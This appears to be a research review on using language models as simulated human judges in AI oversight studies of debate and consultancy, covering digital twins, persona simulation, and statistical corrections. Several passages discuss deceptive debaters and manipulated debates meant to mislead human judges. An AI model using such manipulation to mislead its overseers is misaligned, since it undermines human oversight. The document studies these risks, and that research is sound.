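*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) had a better benchmark for human agreement than any of the debate studies. It used 631 opening speeches on 76 controversial topics, each scored by 15 experienced raters. Human experts gave 152 of the speeches, and older automatic systems produced the rest, some of them by joining arguments that people had written. Raters said on a scale from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that each speech was a good opening speech for its side.

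The researchers gave 23 models the same instructions. To see whether a model could replace a person, they took pairs of raters who had scored at least 50 of the same speeches, replaced one rater in each pair with a model and measured agreement again. Several models did about as well as the person they replaced, and Qwen-72B did better. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did badly.

However, the strong models gave many speeches much lower scores than people did. Qwen-72B and people both gave the human experts' speeches an average of about 4, but Qwen-72B scored speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, at about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did. The model ranked the sources much as people did, but its scores for the experts and GPT-2 were about 2.5 points apart, while people's differed only modestly. A model judge could exaggerate the gap between two protocols in the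 same way.

The choice of measure also changed which models looked most human. Llama-3.1-8B agreed more closely with individual raters than the larger Llama-3.1-70B did, because its scores were spread more like theirs. The larger model ranked the speeches more like the average rater did. A team choosing a simulated judge would have to decide which kind of agreement it needs.

Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write new speeches, and five strong models all rated them above the human experts' speeches. No people rated the new speeches, and the models had already scored machine-written text differently than people did, so their ratings are weak evidence of what a human audience would prefer.

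The study is also only indirectly relevant to oversight. Each speech argued for one side, with no opponent to answer it, and the raters didn't have to decide what was true. A judge can recognise a well-organised speech without noticing that its central claim is false.

### Expert judges

The people in these comparisons were mostly laypeople or trained annotators. A literature search found no study of debate or consultancy that compared expert human judges with models on the same questions. This gap is important because the verdicts a simulation would need to predict are increasingly those of specialists.

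The nearest evidence comes from outside debate. CounselBench, a test of how well models answer counselling questions, collected 2,000 expert evaluations. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that CounselBench's model judges consistently overrated models' answers and overlooked safety problems. This leniency is the opposite of the harsh scoring of machine-written speeches, so researchers can't correct for the difference between model and human judges by always adjusting scores in the same direction.

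A model that predicts laypeople's verdicts may not predict specialists' verdicts. A property lawyer would dismiss the remark about the fitted kitchen at once, even if it misled both the tenant and the model. The lawyer might instead accept a false claim because it resembles a familiar rule, and researchers could not predict that error using a model that imitates tenants perfectly.

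## Simulated participants in the social sciences

Only a few debate studies have compared people's and models' answers to the same questions. Social scientists have made such comparisons on a much larger scale, prompting language models to answer surveys and take part in experiments as if they were people, then checking the answers against results from hundreds of experiments with human participants. Few of those experiments resemble judging a debate, but together they show what models tend to get right about people and what they miss.

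Much of this work tries to predict treatment effects, meaning the differences that interventions make to people's average answers. An example is how much more people support a policy after reading a message about it. The gain in judges' accuracy when debate replaces consultancy is also a treatment effect, so a method that reliably predicted such effects would be useful in oversight research.

### Predicting what an experiment will find

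The best-known positive result comes from a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. The researchers collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects. They had GPT-4 simulate how such samples would respond to the material in each experiment, then calculated the effects from the simulated answers. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, and human forecasters did no better.

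GPT-4 was therefore good at telling large effects from small ones. The correlation doesn't show whether the predictions were the right size, because doubling all of them would leave it unchanged. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) report in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* that later work led by Ashokkumar found that simulations consistently overestimate effects. Ranking 476 effects from very different experiments is also easier than telling two similar versions of a debate protocol apart.

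Simulations are worse at predicting who responds to an intervention than at predicting its average effect. *The AI interviewer* describes a study by Cui and colleagues that repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 as the participant. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An oversight researcher who wants to know whether debate helps experts more than novices is looking for an interaction, and human studies are usually too small to detect one.

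The published results of an experiment may also be in a model's training data. Bafna and colleagues ruled this out by registering their predictions in July 2026, before the Baltimore Area Survey went out to residents. They gave GPT-4.1 the profiles and earlier answers of 1,271 people who had taken the 2025 survey, and had it answer 22 new questions as each of them. Then 1,161 residents answered the real survey. The table shows how closely the simulation's ranking of the questions matched the residents' ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The last column shows how closely the rankings from two random halves of the residents matched each other.

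| Questions ranked by | Simulation and residents | Two halves of the residents |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variance of the answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

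This is good evidence that a simulation can help researchers choose questions, even ones nobody has asked before. The simulation is less reliable for answering any single question. For example, the simulated residents walked a few times a week, while the real ones walked a few times a month.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans for economics experiments and asked them to forecast the effects rather than simulate participants. She used only results that came out after each model's training data ended. On 862 effects from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a forecast based on the average effect in the other papers. For judges who are right about 80% of the time, 0.053 standard deviations is about two percentage points of accuracy. Some errors were much larger,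 and the root mean square error was equivalent to about six points.

If forecasts of debate experiments were equally good, they would be precise enough to help a team decide which protocols to test. They may well be worse, because a model has far fewer debate experiments than economic trials to learn from. A forecast also doesn't provide verdicts on individual questions, so nobody could use it to train a debater.

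### Training a model on human choices

Researchers can also train a model on what people did in earlier experiments. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. On the tenth of participants held out for testing, the resulting model's average score corresponds to giving a probability of about 64% to the option each person chose, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks.

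Centaur also predicted choices better than Llama in experiments that weren't in its training data. One of these, probably the closest to judging an argument, tested logical reasoning with questions based on a law school admission test. The equivalent probability there was about 19% for Centaur and 15% for Llama. These probabilities are lower partly because they depend on the number of possible answers, but both models still failed to predict a lot of human reasoning.

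Most of Centaur's predictions also drew on the same person's earlier choices in the same experiment. An experiment with hundreds of quick gambles provides many earlier choices, but a crowd worker may judge only one debate. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) cautions that the performance of a model like this can't be interpreted without carefully examining its training data.

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues finetuned a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, which improved its predictions for studies it hadn't seen. Oversight researchers could try the same with judges' verdicts, but human studies of debate and related protocols have collected only thousands of them.

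### Copies of real people

A digital twin is a model prompted with detailed information about one person so that it answers as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 Americans and later reran them on Claude Opus 5.5. Each participant gave a two-hour interview to an AI interviewer, then completed surveys, economic games and five experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, the simulations chose the person's own answer this often:

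| Basis for the prediction | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interviews helped substantially. Demographic details, the basis of many persona prompts, were barely more useful than giving everyone the most popular answer. Rahman and colleagues' personas also included each judge's views on COVID-19, so they should have done better than demographic details alone, but they contained far less information than a two-hour interview.

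The interviews didn't help with the economic games, in which people decided how to share or invest real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with the most information had an average error of 0.29, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. An interview may show what people think of themselves but not what they'll do when money is at stake.

Park and colleagues also compared treatment effects in the five experiments. The twins ranked the effects well, with a correlation of 0.92, though five is a very small sample. The typical simulated effect was 8.2 times too large when the twins were given demographic details and still 4.9 times too large when they were given interviews and surveys. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a team that planned its study around an effect inflated 4.9 times would recruit about one twenty-fourth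 of the people it needed.

In one of the five experiments, people showed a nonsignificant effect of 0.04 standard deviations, while the demographic simulations showed a significant effect of 0.23. The twins based on both interviews and surveys correctly showed no significant effect. For judges who are right about 80% of the time, 0.23 standard deviations is about nine percentage points of accuracy. This is nearly as large as the advantage of debate over consultancy in several of the human studies, so a simulation could show an advantage of that size where there is almost none.

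*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui et al., 2025) reports the broadest test of twins, with 19 new preregistered studies and 164 outcomes. Each twin was GPT-4.1 given one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only 0.20, compared with about 0.15 for personas given just demographic details. Other base models didn't do much better, and Centaur did worse than GPT-4.1.

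The twins' answers were off by about a quarter of the scale on average, which gives an "accuracy" of 75%, but random answers scored 63% on the same measure, and a single prompt with no personal information scored 73%. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

The contrast with Park and colleagues comes partly from the questions asked. The General Social Survey asks about settled attitudes, which people often reveal in an interview. Many of Peng and colleagues' outcomes were reactions to something new, such as whether to share a particular article. A judge reading a debate is also reacting to something new, so Peng and colleagues' weaker result is probably the better guide. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because people don't answer consistently themselves. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that this inconsistency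 limits the correlation any twin could reach.

### Why averages are easier than individuals

Suppose five people rate their support for a policy from 1 to 7 before and after reading a message, and a model simulates each of them.

| | Real, before | Real, after | Simulated, before | Simulated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Cara | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Dev | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
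| Eve | 7 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| **Average** | **4** | **5** | **4** | **5** |

The simulation gets both averages right, and therefore the one-point effect of the message. But the correlation between the real and simulated ratings before the message is only 0.16. The simulation also doesn't reproduce the message's effects on individuals, which changed Ben's rating by three points and didn't change Cara's or Eve's. The averages can still be right because people's departures from the average cancel out when researchers add them up, so the model only has to predict how a typical person responds.

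The example also shows one way effects become inflated. Researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation of the answers. The one-point effect is 0.47 standard deviations for the real people and 1.41 for the simulated ones, three times as large, because the simulated people's answers vary too little. The answers from Park and colleagues' richer twins varied more, which partly explains why their effects were less inflated.

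When participants choose between two answers, the same lack of variety can also distort the average. Suppose debate raises the share of people who answer a question correctly from 45% to 55%. If every simulated judge gives the answer that is more popular among people, simulated accuracy on that question will jump from 0% to 100%. Averaging over questions that vary widely in difficulty reduces this exaggeration, but it would be severe if human accuracy were close to 50% on every question.

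Averages aren't always accurate either. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' average differed from people's by about 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking roughly ten people would give an equally good estimate. Ten judgments would measure judges' accuracy with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Simulating thousands more twins wouldn't help, because they would share the same bias.

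### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Researchers who can't yet compare a simulated effect with a real one often check whether the simulated answers look realistic. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested this check on an experiment about climate messages with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three LLMs simulated every participant. Their answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as those of simple regressions. But their estimates of the treatment effects were off by about nine points, twice as much as the regressions' estimates. Across countries, how realistic the answers were was almost unrelated to how accurate the effects were (correlation of 0.10).

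Li and Ji then chose the prompt whose simulated answers best matched those of people who hadn't seen a message, as a researcher without any results would have to. That prompt, which gave the models examples of similar people's answers, made the estimated effects worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. The models were small and already dated (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), so stronger ones might do better.

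An oversight researcher could easily make the same mistake by adjusting personas until simulated judges are as accurate as unaided people, and then trusting the simulation to predict how much debate improves human judges' accuracy. The adjustment might even make that prediction worse, so the researcher would have to check the simulation against a protocol's real effect on people.

There are many such adjustments to choose from. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) varied the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the prompt format and the demographic details. These choices greatly changed how well the simulated answers matched people's, including in a reanalysis of a highly cited study. A researcher who picked a different setup could have been much more optimistic or pessimistic about the method. Committing to one setup in advance, as Bafna and colleagues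 did, at least prevents researchers from picking the most flattering one afterwards.

### Mistakes that models don't make

Oversight researchers care most about judges' errors, and models are bad at imitating these. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) compared models' predictions with people's choices on 9,831 problems, each a choice between two gambles. The textbook rule is to choose the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff times its probability. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with this rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what people would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule and only 0.61 with people's actual choices. Its predictions were closer to people's choices when it was asked to predict what monkeys would choose.

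Researchers may not notice the problem by reading a simulation's reasoning. Liu, Geng and colleagues also cite evidence that people overestimate how rational others are. When people and GPT-4o inferred someone's preferences from that person's choices, their inferences correlated at 0.97. A simulated judge can therefore seem human while making far fewer mistakes than a person would.

More capable models won't necessarily fix this. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested models with experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered questions about preferences more like people, but often gave the rational answer to questions about beliefs. The models were not imitating people, but the result is still relevant to simulating debate judges, because a verdict is a belief about which side is right.

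Models are also poor at simulating less knowledgeable people. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) had six models take a Norwegian reading test as a typical fifth-grader. Real pupils in grades four to six answered 69% of the questions correctly, while the models answered 96% to 99%. The spread of the pupils' scores was closer to that of random guessing than to that of any model. Among each developer's models, the stronger one was less like the pupils.

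*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model can't "unknow" what it has learned, so expert knowledge still shapes its answers when it plays a novice. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls the result competence leakage. In the lease example, a model might play the tenant faithfully for several turns and then reject the remark about the fitted kitchen because it has learned how courts define a furnished flat.

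Balog and Bakken had more success when they limited what the model could use. To imitate a child's limited memory, they had the model first pick out a small number of facts from the text and then answer from those facts alone. This brought its scores closer to the pupils'. Hiding a text from a model judge is also a restriction rather than an instruction, but a judge that reasons better than a layperson will still reason better about the quotations it sees.

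### Arguments meant to persuade

Studies of persuasion are closer to debate than surveys are. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) used an online forum where people post an opinion and say whether a reply changed their mind. Models and people agreed on the strongest signs of a persuasive reply. But novel content and assertive language moved people more than models, while models favoured replies that stayed close to the topic and had certain formatting. Models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility.

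A debater trained against a simulated judge with these preferences might learn to format its speeches neatly and cite impressive authorities, but not to use the assertive style that would sway a person. The wording of the judge's role also matters, since models were harder to persuade when the prompt made them outside observers than when it had them play the person who wrote the post.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) paired 391 people with simulated copies. Each person gave a view on basic income, penalty shootouts or weight-loss drugs, read three messages from other people and then gave their view again. The copies were given the person's starting view, personality and familiarity with the topic. They still didn't reproduce the changes in people's views well, although people read only three messages and their views didn't shift much overall.

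The choice of simulated listener can also change which persuader looks best. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared an ordinary language model with a simulator that tracked a listener's beliefs as linked probabilities. The ordinary model was too easily swayed by a naive persuader, and the two simulators ranked leading AI persuaders differently. This is a serious problem for oversight research, where a team might use simulated judges to decide which debater is most dangerously deceptive.

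None of these studies had a judge read a long exchange between two trained opponents, one of whom had to defend a falsehood, and most used questions with no correct answer. A model could predict how people's opinions shift after a message and still fail to predict which false claims they would believe in a debate.

### Simulating specialists

There is very little evidence on whether models can simulate experts. *The Persona Paradox* (2026) gave models medical personas and found that these improved performance on emergency cases but worsened it in primary care, so telling a model to be a doctor doesn't reliably improve its clinical performance. The study didn't try to predict individual clinicians' decisions, so it doesn't show whether the model would make a doctor's mistakes.

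Peng and colleagues' digital twins were somewhat more accurate for people with more education, which is mildly encouraging for simulating specialists. But specialists are a tiny group, and their publications mostly record their conclusions, not when a clever argument misled them. A model can learn a surgeon's knowledge from textbooks without learning which false claims a tired surgeon would accept.

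Interviews like Park and colleagues' could supply some of what is missing. At the $119 an hour assumed earlier for specialists, interviewing 40 of them for two hours each would cost $9,520, less than a fifth of the estimated pay for 400 specialist judgments. In their study, however, the interviews improved predictions of attitudes and personality but not of behavior in economic games. Specialists may also not know which arguments would fool them, so researchers would still need some of their real verdicts to check whether the simulation worked.

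## Getting more from each human judgment

Simulated judges can't yet replace people, so a team that can afford only a few hundred human judgments has to use them well. Some designs change only how people take part, while others add verdicts from models and use the human judgments to correct them.

### Repeating judges and questions

If every judge serves under both debate and consultancy, a team has to recruit, screen and train about half as many people, but it needs almost as many judgments. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a formula for paired designs, in which the saving in judgments depends on how closely a judge's results under the two protocols are correlated. With the correlation of 0.05 assumed earlier, detecting an improvement from 74% to 84% takes 244 judgments per protocol instead of 257. The team recruits 244 people instead of 514,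 but still pays for 488 judgments.

When the same person judges under two protocols, the first may change how they judge under the second. Someone who has just watched a debater expose an opponent's misleading quotation may be more suspicious of the lone adviser in a consultancy, which would make consultancy look safer than it is. Starting half the judges with each protocol balances the effect of practice but doesn't fully remove a carry-over effect that is stronger in one order than the other.

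Using the same questions under both protocols, with different judges, probably saves more. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, questions varied so much in difficulty that two people's results on the same question would have a correlation of roughly 0.15. If that correlation held across protocols, the comparison above would need about 219 judgments per protocol. That number may be too low for other studies, since these questions varied in difficulty partly because GPT-4 had answered some of them wrongly. But the design has no downside as long as nobody sees the same question twice.

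### Recording probabilities

A judge who is 51% sure gives the same verdict as one who is 99% sure, so recording only the verdict loses information about the judge's confidence. The benefit of recording probabilities depends on how the team uses them.

Suppose every judge is either 60% or 90% sure of an answer, and that judges in each group are right exactly that often. Half of the judges are 90% sure under consultancy and two thirds are under debate, which raises accuracy from 75% to 80%. The table shows how many judgments it takes to detect this difference with 80% power.

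| Outcome measured | Consultancy | Debate | Judgments per protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of verdicts that are right | 75% | 80% | about 1,090 |
| Average probability given to the right answer | 67% | 72% | about 370 |
| Average squared error of that probability | 0.165 | 0.140 | about 1,080 |

The average probability that judges give to the right answer needs only a third as many judgments as counting verdicts, because it varies much less from judge to judge. However, it rewards overconfidence. If the judges who were 60% sure said 90% instead, without being right more often, their average would rise from 52% to 58%. Their squared error would correctly get worse, from 0.24 to 0.33, but in this example using squared error saves almost no judgments compared with counting verdicts.

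The saving depends on trusting judges' reported confidence. But the judges in Michael and colleagues' study were overconfident, and a persuasive dishonest debater could make judges more overconfident. A team could reasonably use judges' average probabilities to choose between protocols in a pilot and still count correct verdicts in the final test.

### Asking before and after

Some judges would have been right without help. A team can account for this by asking for an answer both before and after the debate. Carro and colleagues did so, and their counts imply a correlation of about 0.5 between being right before a debate and being right afterwards.

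Regression adjustment subtracts only the part of the first result that helps predict the second. If $r$ is the correlation between the two results, this multiplies the variance by about $1-r^2$, so at $r = 0.5$ a team needs a quarter fewer judgments. A simpler method is to subtract the whole first result from the second and compare the average gains. If the two results vary equally, this multiplies the variance by $2(1-r)$, which saves nothing at $r = 0.5$ and makes the comparison less precise at lower correlations.

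Regression adjustment gives an advantage of about 14 points in Carro and colleagues' comparison of debate with consultancy, between the 9-point difference in final accuracy and the 19-point difference in gains. This estimate assumes that the two groups differed only by chance at the start, and that first answers predict final ones equally well under both protocols.

*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller but useful saving in a real experiment that tested a new way of ranking search results on a consumer online platform. In an analysis of 5,000 of the platform's users, adjusting for each user's behaviour before the experiment cut the variance by 15.5%. Adjusting for a language model's prediction instead cut it by 1.3%, and using both cut it by 16.4%.

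Asking judges for their answer beforehand helps only if they have some idea of what it is. Judges who haven't read a QuALITY story are mostly guessing, so their first answers would predict little. Asking may also change the result, because people who have committed to an answer may be slower to give it up. A team worried about this could ask only a random half of its judges beforehand and compare the two halves' final accuracy.

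### Stopping early

A study can also end once the evidence is strong enough. Liu and colleagues paused their study three times, but only to check for problems with the data. If a team tested for significance at four evenly spaced pauses and stopped as soon as p fell below 0.05, it would find an effect about 13% of the time when none existed.

A stricter threshold fixes this. A team that checks its results halfway and again at the end can keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% by requiring p < 0.029 both times. For the ten-point comparison, this raises the maximum from 257 judgments per protocol to 285. But if the effect is real, the study will stop at the halfway check nearly half the time, so it will need only about 219 on average.

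Stopping early exaggerates the estimated effect. At the halfway point, only a difference of at least 10.4 points would be significant, so if the true difference is 10 points, studies that stop there would estimate it at about 14 on average. Early stopping therefore suits a team that needs to choose a protocol more than one that needs to know how much the protocol helps. It is most useful with specialists, whose judgments are slow to collect and expensive.

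### Keeping a panel

With a standing panel, a team can screen and train judges once, use them in many studies, and try a new rule within days. But repeated judgments from the same people provide limited information, and the team also risks fitting the protocol to its panel. If it tries ten versions of the rules on the same 20 people and each time keeps whichever version worked better, some of the improvement will be luck, and some will reflect these judges' particular habits.

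Experienced judges may also learn the debaters' tricks, which makes the results misleading if the eventual overseers will be ordinary users rather than full-time professionals. A sensible compromise is to develop the protocol with the panel, then test the final version once on people who have never seen the protocol.

### Letting models choose what people test

If each version of a protocol needs 257 human judgments, comparing 40 versions against a common baseline takes about 10,500, including those for the baseline. In a two-stage design, models judge all 40 versions first, and people judge only the few that score best. If four versions reach the second stage, testing them and the baseline takes 1,285 human judgments.

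Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, discuss this approach as "simulate-then-validate". They consider it less risky than substituting models for people, because people still provide the final check, but they warn about false positives. They cite Cui and colleagues' replications of psychology experiments, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that weren't significant in people.

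Rates like these would make significance useless as a filter. If four of the 40 versions really helped people, about three of them would pass, along with 30 of the other 36. About 10% of the versions that passed would be useful, the same share as before filtering. Ranking the versions by the size of the simulated effect and keeping the top few should work better, since models are fairly good at telling large effects from small ones, though they are less reliable when effects are near zero. Hullman and colleagues describe simulated social experiments that got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, with both mistakes among the smaller effects.

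The opposite mistake, discarding a version that helps people but not models, is harder to notice because no later human result will reveal it. Khan and colleagues' model judges did worse when they could ask questions, so a screen using them would have discarded interactive debate, even if it would have helped a confused layperson.

### What six models did to one human study

Liu and colleagues used models to select debates rather than protocols. A manipulated debate passed if at least one of six models (from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it.

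In the published verdicts, 38 of the 64 manipulated debates passed with only one model switching its verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched in 24 debates and GPT-5.4 in 23, but Gemini 3.1 Pro switched in only four. The same manipulation could also have very different effects from one draft to the next. For the story about a leprechaun's trophy, the researchers made two versions in which the debater accusing the innocent suspect used jargon. One version changed a single model's verdict, and the other changed five.

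A rule like this can also let through manipulations that do nothing. Suppose three models start on each side and each has a 10% chance of changing its verdict for no good reason. About one draft in five would pass by luck, so a team that kept rewriting would get one through in about five attempts. Luck in the screening can't explain the human result, because the 8.6-point shift towards the manipulated side came from 369 new people.

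The 8.6 points describe only debates that passed the screening. To pass, a manipulation had to move at least one model and not backfire with any. People therefore never saw a manipulation that might fool them but had no effect on any of the six models, which is the kind a laboratory relying on simulated judges would most need to know about. The most effective manipulation of people could be much stronger than any in the study.

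The study also can't show how well the models predicted people's verdicts. In the debates that passed, manipulation raised the share of model verdicts for the manipulated side by about 25 percentage points, three times the shift in human verdicts. But the researchers had chosen the debates using those same model verdicts, which inflates the figure. They had registered a hypothesis that people and models would differ but left the comparison out, partly because the debates selected by models had shifted people in the same direction. That agreement is encouraging, but without human verdicts on some rejected drafts, nobody can tell whether screening with models worked better than picking drafts at random.

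### Correcting the simulated average

Prediction-powered inference measures the error in models' simulated verdicts on debates that people have also judged, so it doesn't have to assume that those verdicts are right, or even unbiased. For one protocol, it works as follows.

1. A simulated judge gives verdicts on a large pool of debates.
2. The researchers choose a random sample of similar debates and have people judge them.
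3. The simulated judge gives verdicts on that sample too, and the researchers calculate how far its accuracy differs from people's.
4. They add the difference to the simulated judge's accuracy on the large pool.

Let $\tilde f_j$ be 1 if the simulated judge is right on debate $j$ in the large pool of $N$ debates, and 0 if it is wrong. On the $n$ debates in the sample, $f_i$ records the same thing for the simulated judge and $Y_i$ for the person. The estimate of human accuracy is

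$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

Suppose the simulated judge is right on 70% of 5,000 debates. On another 400, it is right on 72% and people are right on 66%. The correction is −6 points, so the estimate of human accuracy is 64%. This is lower than the 66% that people scored because the 400 debates were slightly easier for the simulated judge than the other 5,000.

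That reasoning is only as good as the simulated judge's sense of what people find easy. A tuned version of the method therefore gives the adjustment a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\left(\bar{\tilde f} - \bar f\right)$$

The bars stand for averages. A weight of 1 gives the first formula, and a weight of 0 leaves the model out. If simulated verdicts are plentiful and vary as much as human ones, the best weight is $\rho$, the correlation between them. With $\rho = 0.24$, the estimate in the example is 65.5%, close to what people scored.

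With the best weight, $n$ human verdicts provide about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

verdicts would without the model. The table shows what this means for 400 human verdicts, and what happens without tuning.

| Correlation between simulated and human verdicts | Value of 400 human verdicts, tuned | Value of 400 human verdicts, untuned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 200 |
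| 0.24 | 424 | 263 |
| 0.5 | 533 | 400 |
| 0.8 | 1,111 | 1,000 |

The correlation of 0.24 calculated earlier for people and GPT-4o in Rahman and colleagues' debates would make each human verdict worth about 6% more, while a correlation of 0.8 would make each worth about 2.8 verdicts. Below a correlation of 0.5, the untuned version makes the estimate worse because it adds the model's irrelevant errors.

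Arbour and colleagues found the same thing in two experiments from Peng and colleagues' digital-twin research, each with 600 people. GPT-5.4's predictions correlated with people's choices at about 0.13 and 0.37. The untuned correction increased the variance by 36% and 8%, while regression adjustment, which tunes the weight automatically, reduced it by 2% and 14%. Using predictions to fill in what each person would have done in the other condition was much worse. In one experiment, which compared opt-in and opt-out wording for green energy, this method turned a real difference of 25 points into one of 20 points in the opposite direction.

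Even the tuned version can make the estimate worse when there are very few human verdicts, because the team has to estimate the weight from them. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show that for normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of human verdicts. With a correlation of 0.24, the method needs at least 20 verdicts. A safer version, which estimates the weight on one half of the data and applies it to the other, needs about 39. Most debate studies have more than that in total, but a study in which a dozen surgeons each judge one case does not.

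### Why the gain is usually small

To help compare two protocols, simulated verdicts need to predict human verdicts under both. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, GPT-4o agreed with people about as often as expected by chance. If simulated and human verdicts have a correlation of 0.24 with debate and zero with consultancy, the ten-point comparison needs 251 human judgments per protocol instead of 257. With a correlation of 0.8 under both, it would need 93.

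Better models might not get close to a correlation of 0.8, because people may be too unpredictable. A simulated judge that knew exactly what share of people would be right on each debate still couldn't predict which individuals would be wrong. If two people's results on the same debate have a correlation of 0.15, as assumed above, even this judge would have a correlation of only 0.39 with one person's verdicts, and the gain would be 18%. Reaching 0.8 without knowing anything about the individual would require a correlation of 0.64 between people, which at 70% accuracy means that two people would agree on about 85% of debates.

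Pairing questions also reduces how much a simulated judge can help. When each question appears under both protocols, its difficulty mostly cancels out of the comparison. Under Chen and colleagues' paired formula, a simulated judge then helps only if it predicts how much better people do on a question under one protocol than under the other. A model that is good at identifying hard questions may be useless for this.

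The debates that people judge also have to be a random sample. If researchers send people only the debates on which models disagree, the error they measure won't apply to the rest, unless they know each debate's chance of selection and weight the results by it. The method suits finished transcripts better than live debates, because when a judge's questions shape the debate, the person and the model judge different arguments.

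### Mixed subjects

Social scientists have built a study design around this correction. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) treat human answers as the gold standard and models' predictions as extra observations that may or may not be informative. They also give a power analysis for choosing how many of each to buy.

van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, work through an example with a budget of $5,000. A human answer costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. Their software recommends 970 people and predictions for 7,500 simulated participants under both conditions. The standard error is 0.043, compared with 0.060 for spending everything on 1,000 people, so giving up 30 people improves the precision as much as adding about 900 would. But they invented the data, with correlations of roughly 0.64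 and 0.77 between predictions and answers.

Gains in practice have been modest. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska's team combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, and the result was equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions. That implies a correlation of about 0.35 between the predicted and human decisions. Another team gained up to 14% on two large social surveys. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether researchers who have collected enough human answers to correct a model reliably might be just as satisfied using those answers alone.

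They still prefer correction to the common alternative, which is to check that a model resembles people in one setting and then trust it in another. High accuracy doesn't justify that trust, because the model's errors may differ between conditions. They describe a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate produced such biased estimates that 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. In a debate study, a simulated judge that matched people under debate but scored consultancy five points too low would add five points to debate's apparent advantage. Collecting more of its verdicts would narrow the confidence interval without removing this error.

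### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Training a model on verdicts raises a related question about how to spend a labeling budget. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3 8B to answer two-option questions. They assumed that an accurate label cost $1 and a cheap one cost 10 cents. The cheap labels came from a much smaller model and were often wrong.

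With a budget of up to $64, they got the best results by spending everything on cheap labels. From $1,024 upwards, accurate labels alone were best on average. In between, it helped to train on many cheap labels first and then on some accurate ones. At $257, the best mixture was about 90% cheap labels by number and gave 77% accuracy. Buying the accurate labels for the questions where the partly trained model's predictions were least certain raised this to 79%.

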